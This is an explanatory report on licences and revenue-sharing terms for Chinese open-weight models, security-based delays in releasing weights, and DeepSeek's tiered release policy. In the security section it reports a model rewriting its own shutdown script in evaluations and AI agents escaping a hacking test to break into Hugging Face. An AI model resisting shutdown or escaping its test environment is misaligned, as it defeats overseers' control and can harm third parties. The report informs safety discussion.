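Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi K3 have similar licences, but they treat the first two companies in opposite ways. The host needs an agreement with Moonshot but is too small to need one with Alibaba. The assistant seller needs an agreement with Alibaba but probably not with Moonshot, whose licence would likely treat its product as a harness for end users. At $5 million a month, the seller is also well below the point where it would have to display Kimi's name. Alibaba's terms protect Qoder and QwenWork as well as its cloud. Moonshot sells similar products, Kimi Code and Kimi Work, but its licence doesn't protect them.

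The bank can use four of the six models without asking anyone, as long as it keeps the use internal. Moonshot defines internal use strictly, ruling out making even the model's outputs available to third parties. If bank staff used Kimi to draft letters to customers, that would not count as internal use. The bank still wouldn't need an agreement, because sending the letters wouldn't make it a host. But on a literal reading, a very large bank might have to display "Kimi K3" on the screen of its mortgage service, which Moonshot is unlikely to have intended.

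M3 is harder for the bank to assess because MiniMax wrote no exemption for internal use. If staff use the model to check loan applications, MiniMax could argue that the bank is using M3 for its loan products, which surely earn more than $20 million a year. The bank could argue that customers never use the model, but a cautious bank would send the email.

Both kinds of user would find it simplest to buy access to Kimi K3 through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners", because Moonshot waives the agreement and the display rule for anyone who does. This also gives hosts a reason to become partners, since they can then promise customers that neither requirement applies to them.

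eWeek predicted that Alibaba's terms would make "any truly successful enterprise" pay eventually. That is an exaggeration. A hospital group or a supermarket chain with revenue of $5 billion could build Qwen3.8-Max into its operations without ever paying, since it is neither a host nor a seller of work assistants. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) gave a better account when it described the licence as protection for Alibaba's platform.

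### How much a revenue share could bring in

Supporters see these licences as a way to pay for open releases. *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) reported that the investment bank Goldman Sachs expected Chinese developers to start charging cloud platforms for hosting their models, an arrangement the bank called "paid weights". Developers could then earn money from popular models without closing them.

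The forecast was coming true when Dina's story appeared on 28 July. The story said that Kimi K3 had open-source terms and that anyone could host it for free, but Moonshot had published the weights the day before with the clause that stopped large hosts from doing so. Ten days later, according to 凤凰网's *开源AI“免费午餐”结束？* (2026), Reuters reported that Alibaba planned to take a share of revenue from major users of Qwen3.8-Max. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) also reported the plan. Goldman has so far been wrong about Z.ai, which published GLM-5.3 without a hosting fee.

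凤凰网 reported that Moonshot's share was up to 30% of revenue and that Alibaba was still discussing its own figure. The earlier example of Heron, the invented developer, can show what difference the percentage makes. Heron charges $1.00 per million tokens and spends $0.75 of that on running the model. If Heron sells 100 trillion tokens and a rival host with the same costs sells another 100 trillion at the same price, the host's sales come to $100 million.

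| Heron's share of the host's revenue | Host's profit | Heron's income, including its own sales |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25 million | $25 million |
| 10% | $15 million | $35 million |
| 20% | $5 million | $45 million |
| 30% | Loss of $5 million | $55 million, if the host carries on |

If Heron had kept the model closed and served every customer itself, it would have made $50 million. With a 20% share, it makes most of that. At 30%, the host would have to raise its price to about $1.07 to break even, and customers would switch to Heron, which still charges $1.00. For a model with thin margins, a 30% share therefore has much the same effect as keeping the model closed, unless Heron has run out of chips and customers have no alternative.

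Moonshot's margins may well be larger than Heron's. K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens at launch, so a host that charged the same and paid the full 30% would keep $10.50 per million output tokens. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven hosts selling K3 through OpenRouter on the day the weights came out. Most charged the same as Moonshot and none charged less, and the licence may be why. But first-day prices are weak evidence, and few companies had chips to spare for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

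Licence fees could help the developers without covering their research costs. Fireworks AI, a Californian host, had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue. If all of that came from Chinese models and Fireworks paid 30% of it in fees, the developers would receive $300 million a year between them, less than Z.ai alone spent on research in the first half of 2026. The true figure must be much lower, because some of Fireworks' revenue comes from other models and DeepSeek's licence doesn't require hosts to pay.

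### Deals with hosts

Some hosts have signed agreements with Moonshot. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT firm, said in July that it had a revenue-sharing agreement with the company, according to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue-sharing deals with US tech giants*. Together AI, an American host, announced a "strategic partnership" to serve Moonshot's Kimi models.

The largest American cloud companies are harder to persuade. The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3* pointed out two practical problems. The fee depends on how many tokens are used, and the company that owes the fee would be the one counting them. Customers will also want to know whether Moonshot can see what they send to the model. Moonshot might want some access to check the bill, but the more it gets, the fewer companies will trust the service with their data.

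Microsoft's customers can already use K3 through Fireworks, without Microsoft hosting it. *FW-Kimi-K3*, a page in Microsoft's model catalogue, calls the service a "Non-Microsoft Product" and warns that customers' data will leave Microsoft's systems. Under Moonshot's definition, a company that only relays requests to somebody else's servers doesn't run Model as a Service. Microsoft may therefore be able to offer K3 this way without its own Model as a Service agreement, leaving Fireworks to deal with Moonshot. But Microsoft runs other models for customers, so it would need an agreement to host K3 itself.

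### Why critics object

Each custom licence adds legal work for a company that hosts many models. Brand and Lambert argued that unclear terms discourage adoption when many other models, open and closed, are available. A host with $30 million in revenue can start selling DeepSeek's V4-Pro immediately, but to sell K3 it must first negotiate with a company in Beijing, without knowing the price in advance.

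Interconnected called Moonshot's $20 million threshold "comically low" and said that almost every cloud platform reselling models was already over it. Moonshot's clause therefore affects nearly the whole hosting industry, while Z.ai's affects only a handful of very large companies.

People have long disagreed about what to call such models. None of the four licences meets the usual definition of open source. Even Z.ai's licence, with its very high threshold, fails because it makes one kind of use depend on the developer's approval, as noze explained. K3 is open-weight in the ordinary sense, since anyone can download it and most people can use it freely, though a user on Hugging Face argued that it was "not even open weights" but a "licensable model". Willison gave Moonshot credit for consistently calling the model open-weight rather than open source.

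While Chinese developers were adding conditions, Google and Meta switched their open models to Apache 2.0, according to Brand and Lambert. Meta's Llama licence had for years been the standard example of a supposedly open model with restrictions. A host that gives away Gemma does Google little harm, because Google sells its best models, the Gemini family, as a closed service. Moonshot, by contrast, publishes the same model it sells, which is its best. Alibaba follows Google's approach with its smaller models, which it mostly releases under Apache 2.0, and Moonshot's approach with the one Max model it has published.

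### The risk of a contract with a Chinese company

The most serious objection concerns American law. An American host that downloads a model under the MIT licence does not deal with the developer. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who argued that it is unclear whether courts would let the government ban such downloads. A download might count as a transfer of information, which is exempt from some of the relevant controls.

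A host that signs an agreement with Moonshot gives up much of that protection. The US Department of Commerce can block technology "transactions" with companies linked to foreign adversaries, though it has so far made little use of this power. It would be hard to argue that a contract with monthly payments isn't a transaction. The government could also add Moonshot to a list of companies that Americans may not do business with, which would plainly rule out a revenue-sharing deal. Interconnected likewise argued that revenue brings exposure to regulation.

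The Next Web reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, had suggested adding Moonshot to trade blacklists. American officials accused the company of copying other developers' models by training on their outputs, and of obtaining chips illegally. Moonshot denies both accusations.

If the government did act, the customers of American hosts would suffer too. A software firm whose product used K3 through a host might have to find another model at short notice. A bank running K3 on its own machines would be less vulnerable, because it doesn't need a contract with Moonshot.

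Permissive terms don't remove the risk, however. The Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek's models in federal procurement even though DeepSeek uses the MIT licence. The contract does change how easily the government can extend restrictions to private companies that sell a model to other private companies.

Z.ai's licence doesn't ask for money, so there is less of a transaction to block. But it may still be awkward for American cloud companies, which would have to let a Chinese developer review their security on the developer's terms. Many would rather not offer GLM-5.3, or would instead offer GLM-5.2, which is older but has a plain MIT licence.

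### The terms of later models

Alibaba tightened its terms soon after Qwen3.8-Max. The Community License on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has no revenue threshold, so even a two-person start-up needs a separate licence before it can sell access to the model or build a coding assistant on it. This is strange, because Flash-Next is far smaller than Qwen3.8-Max, with 125 billion parameters plus another 51 billion in lookup tables. One user soon started a thread on its Hugging Face page titled "Why isn't it Apache 2.0 licensed?" Brand and Lambert describe the model as a preview of a new design, which might explain why Alibaba was protective of it, but the company went back to Apache 2.0 for Qwen4-35B-A3B in December.

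Moonshot began selling its next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as a service on 23 October and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). TechNode confirmed on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face, so the wait was about the same as for K3. The new model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as K3, and uses about 104 billion of them in each step. Moonshot improved it mainly with further training for programming, 3D design, financial research and long agent tasks.

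Artificial Analysis scored the model at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53. Willison wrote that no open-weight model had come so close to the frontier before. Huawei announced support for running it on two lines of its own chips, which should help Chinese hosts that can't buy enough of Nvidia's.

Moonshot charged $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3 had cost at launch. This could hurt its partners, because a host that matches the new price and pays a 30% share keeps $7 per million output tokens, down from $10.50, while a model of the same size probably costs about as much to run. A developer can reduce its rivals' margins both by taking a share of their sales and by lowering the price they have to match. Hosts negotiating with Moonshot would benefit from asking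 for a percentage share that falls when the price does.

Neither Willison nor TechNode described the licence for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* again called the model "open-weight". Moonshot probably kept the hosting clause, since K3.1 Pro is a better model and the company had introduced the clause only three months earlier. But a host should check the licence file, because these companies have changed their terms from one model to the next.

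*China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) called K3.1 Pro "open-source", the looser term. The Communist Party-owned newspaper assured readers that companies can publish their models and still make money through hosting, agent platforms and fine-tuning, but it didn't mention charging other hosts.

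## Security as a reason to delay or withhold weights

In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks, saying that the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it needed more testing. In December DeepSeek published rules under which it may never release the weights of some models. Neither company gave money as a reason, but both sell access to their models, and withholding the weights prevents other companies from selling access to the same models.

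### What a developer can't do after release

A developer that hosts a language model can tighten its safeguards at any time, as ByteDance did with Seedance, and close the account of a user who seems to be planning an attack. It can do neither with downloaded copies. Cheung and Wang point out in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that once people have modified the weights and passed them on, neither the developer nor a regulator can see where they went.

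Some safeguards remain in a model after its weights are released. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a copy of the weights can train the refusals away. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo. This probably works better for biology than for hacking, because a model that can't find security flaws is of little use for fixing them.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to evaluate the August version of V4-Pro. According to ChinaTechNews, the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's server filters and 12% of the time with them. People who run the weights themselves don't have these filters unless they add their own.

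An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run such models at a threatening scale. This is only partly reassuring, because a criminal gang can rent a server and needs far fewer chips than a company with millions of customers.

### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The results still surprised the company. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 says the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected", and gives these scores from Z.ai's own tests:

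| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Find flaws in source code | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | Turn flaws into working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, six hours | Exploit flaws in 869 tasks | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 came first on CyberGym, but only by about ten tasks out of 1,507. DeepSeek's August version of V4-Pro, also an open-weight model, scored 83.3%, so on this test GLM-5.3 added little to what people could download anyway. The exploitation scores are a better reason for caution, since they more than doubled in one generation. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai set out to make the model better at finding flaws, and that it also became much better at exploiting them.

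GLM-5.3 was near the top in general ability. It scored 60 on the Intelligence Index, level with Kimi K3 and 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.

Axios reported that only selected security partners would get access to the model, in controlled environments. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* listed it as available through Z.ai's subscriptions and API, so the delay applied only to the weights. Perhaps the partners got a version with fewer restrictions.

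It is hard to say what the two weeks achieved, because Z.ai didn't describe in its model card what the partners found or what it changed as a result. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after release, so any refusals it added could be temporary. A delay also gives software makers time to repair flaws before attackers get the model, and those repairs last. But two weeks is short for this, since security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details.

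### How to tell security from business

A developer with a security motive and one with a commercial motive may both start by offering the model only through an API. Their later actions reveal more about which motive they have.

A developer worried about misuse should hold back its most dangerous models, whether or not they sell well. It might publish a large, general model and withhold a small one that specialises in hacking. It should also be willing to lose some income, for example by vetting customers before they can use the hosted version. It has no security reason to stop a careful rival from hosting the model with equally good filters, so a developer that refuses every rival host is probably protecting its sales.

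By these standards, Alibaba's closures in spring 2026 look commercial. It closed an image generator and a speech model along with Qwen3.6-Plus, and didn't say that any of them was dangerous. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) also thought business was the most likely reason for closing the best Qwen3.6 model. With Qwen4-Max in November, Alibaba reportedly removed training data that would have made the model better at hacking. It still withheld the weights, although removing the data should have made them safer to publish.

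The evidence is mixed on whether security concerns delayed GLM-5.3's weights. Z.ai gave a specific danger and a date, and then published the weights. But it had delayed GLM-5.1 for 11 days without giving a security reason, so GLM-5.3's weights might have come out about two weeks late anyway.

GLM-5.4 is a more convincing case. Z.ai kept the model off its regular paid API for nine days in November and December, pending a safety assessment. A company that cared only about sales would have opened the API immediately, unless it was short of chips. The delay makes it more believable that security is also a reason for withholding the weights, though Z.ai benefits commercially while it withholds them.

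### Was the alarm justified?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 on 17 August by warning that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and some weeks earlier its own agents had escaped from a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

That incident also gave Z.ai its best argument. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, the safeguards on American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reported. Investigators have to ask detailed questions about malicious code, and a filter may be unable to tell these from an attacker's. Z.ai argued that a world with "open attack surfaces" also needs "an open shield". It reported that GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including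 some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

The argument supports giving defenders access more strongly than it supports giving everyone the weights. Z.ai could scan Linux from its own servers without releasing the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic let organisations register to use their most capable hacking models, which could help a company like Hugging Face without helping a gang. But registration takes time during an emergency, and a victim may not want to send its logs to an outside company. Downloadable weights solve both problems for defenders, but they also give attackers the same immediate, private access. The same day's Axios story mentioned an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents.

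The best independent evidence from that summer is a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3 by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). They ran two kinds of test and published the results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

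The second test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert around 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-run company should be harder to break into.

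These results put Kimi K3 well behind the leaders. But the testers turned off the American models' safeguards, which customers can't do, to measure the models' full ability. Kimi K3's safeguards were on, or at least didn't stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal may therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that refuses.

The gap was also narrowing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that the UK institute had found this for 2026 as a whole (Clark, *Import AI 465*, 2026). On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2, the best open model in June, scored 24%, followed by Kimi K3 with 32% in July and GLM-5.3 with 54% in August. The last figure comes from Z.ai, but is probably comparable because the company's figures for the other two models match the governments'. The assessment of Kimi K3 was therefore a poor guide to the open models available a few weeks later.

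### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026

DeepSeek's policy requires separate approvals for hosting a model and for publishing its weights, so a model can be approved for hosting but not for weight release.

The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. DeepSeek defines loss of control as humans no longer being able to reliably steer, change or shut down a model, and includes self-copying, deception and power-seeking, according to 新京报's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026).

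In each area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available protections reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026) notes in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that a model may be able to deceive people but show no tendency to. Models that DeepSeek plans to publish must be tested without the server's filters, because future users won't have those filters.

DeepSeek then gives the model a separate level for each area by comparing it with other developers' models. 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), a Chinese technology site's walk through the document, gives the rules:

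| Level | Ability in the risk area | Can DeepSeek publish the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Yes, after the usual checks |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed ones | Only after a red-line analysis and on three conditions |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | No, unless the analysis finds a documented safety margin |

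A red line is a risk that DeepSeek won't accept, and the analysis estimates how close the model comes to it. The three conditions for L2 are:

- DeepSeek must apply its protections strictly, preferring those that still work after release.
- It must complete the tests without filters and consider releasing the model in stages.
- Its ethics committee must explicitly approve.

The committee has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also requires model testers to be organisationally independent of those who manage releases. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company can pause the release, choose another version of the model, or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

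### An example

Suppose DeepSeek tests a new model in all four areas. The scores here are invented, and a higher score means a more dangerous ability.

| Risk area | Best open model | Best closed model | New model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 55 | 78 | 62 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 50 | 70 | 41 | L1 |
| Manipulation | 48 | 66 | 48 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 60 | 35 | L1 |

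DeepSeek could offer this model through its API with filters while it decided separately whether to release the weights. To release them, it would need red-line analyses for cyberattacks and manipulation, where the new model only matches the best open one. If both analyses went well and the committee agreed, DeepSeek might give the weights to a few researchers first and to everyone a month later.

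A score of 80 for cyberattacks would have made the model L3 in that area, even if it was mediocre at everything else. DeepSeek could then keep it on the API, show that it was still safely below the red line, or retrain it. If retraining lowered the score to 50, the model would be L1 for cyberattacks, though the committee would still have to approve because of manipulation.

Suppose the model scores 62 as before, but a rival publishes a model that scores 65 for cyberattacks the week before DeepSeek decides. DeepSeek's model drops to L1 in that area even though it is no safer. This is partly reasonable, because attackers can already download a more capable model. But if every developer reasoned this way, one careless release would relax the rules for all of them. DeepSeek plans to record how much each model adds to the risk, alone and combined with others, but it isn't clear whether that could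 block an L1 release.

### Objections to DeepSeek's rules

ChinaTechNews objects that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and that it doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models.

GLM-5.3 shows how much room DeepSeek's rules leave for judgement. If they had applied in August, the model's CyberGym score would have made it L3, because it beat the leading closed models. Its ExploitBench score, well above Kimi K3's but far below those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, would have made it L2. The developer would have needed a documented safety margin under one test but not the other. DeepSeek's experts can choose between the tests, whether because one better measures real danger or because its result is more convenient.

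Fixed limits also have problems. By August, five of the eight models in Z.ai's comparison scored between 80% and 85% on CyberGym, so a limit of 80%, for example, would have applied to most of them without identifying which could carry out a serious attack. A good policy probably needs judgement, in which case outsiders need to see the reasoning behind it.

DeepSeek promises to confirm in each model card that it carried out its evaluation, and to summarise the results and the reasons for its release decision. Withholding the rest is partly defensible, since a full account of how a model could help make a biological weapon might help somebody make one. That is a much weaker reason to withhold the level the model reached in each area.

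Another worry is that the L3 rule gives DeepSeek a respectable reason to close its best model just as it takes on new investors. The committee's members work for the company, and 刘 doubted whether companies' self-imposed promises would hold when they conflicted with commercial interests. If DeepSeek withheld a model as L3 and independent testers found it clearly weaker than the leading closed models in all four areas, the security explanation would look doubtful.

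The policy may also affect DeepSeek's licence. 智东西 reports that the licence and acceptable-use terms for open releases are to cover the dangers the policy identifies. DeepSeek would have to add such terms to its usual MIT licence or replace it, though a criminal could ignore the new terms.

### Beijing's position

Xi Jinping, China's leader, backed both openness and control in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. His first of four points was to encourage "open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", and his second was to keep AI secure and always under human control, according to the summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). Nine days earlier Xi had called AI an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", which Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) read as a shift towards a more worried tone.

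The first point may not be a promise to keep publishing weights, though some people read it as one. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* points out that the Chinese term for "open source" is broad enough to include chip designs, so the government could restrict models without abandoning the slogan. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, traces the phrase to a 2017 plan that predates modern language models. He concludes that the government wants both openness and security and hasn't decided how to balance them.

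The government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek's V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, but it let all three go ahead, which is good evidence for Webster's argument. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights help China make up for its shortage of chips, give Chinese chipmakers models to design for, and let banks and the military run AI offline with secret data.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change this, since the state already watches the platforms where they would have to organise. A serious cyberattack, or a demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen, seems more likely to change it. Even then, officials might demand safer training data or better refusals instead of banning releases. Leading Chinese models were roughly six months behind American ones by the usual estimate, so officials may expect any disaster to happen to an American company first.

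Officials were already considering limits by that summer. The Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restrictions on the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report of 7 July that Cheung and Wang cite. At a court's roundtable in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University had proposed three tiers. Ordinary models would need only a filing, frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and models that affect national security would generally stay closed. His proposal resembles DeepSeek's later policy, except that the state would make the decisions.

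In October Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including language models. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), the controls would apply to transferring a Chinese model or running it on servers abroad, but not to overseas customers using it through an API, website or app. On 22 October an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas.

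These export controls mainly govern which technology leaves the country. A government worried about hackers would instead test what a model can do, whoever uses it. The controls also happen to favour selling API access, the business that closed developers prefer. Under the draft, selling that access abroad would need no registration, but letting an American company host the weights might.

The draft adds a third possible reason for a developer to withhold weights, one the developer might not want to mention. Alibaba closed Qwen4-Max less than a month after the draft appeared. But Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and People's Daily praised the release later that month, so the government evidently hadn't turned against publishing flagship weights.
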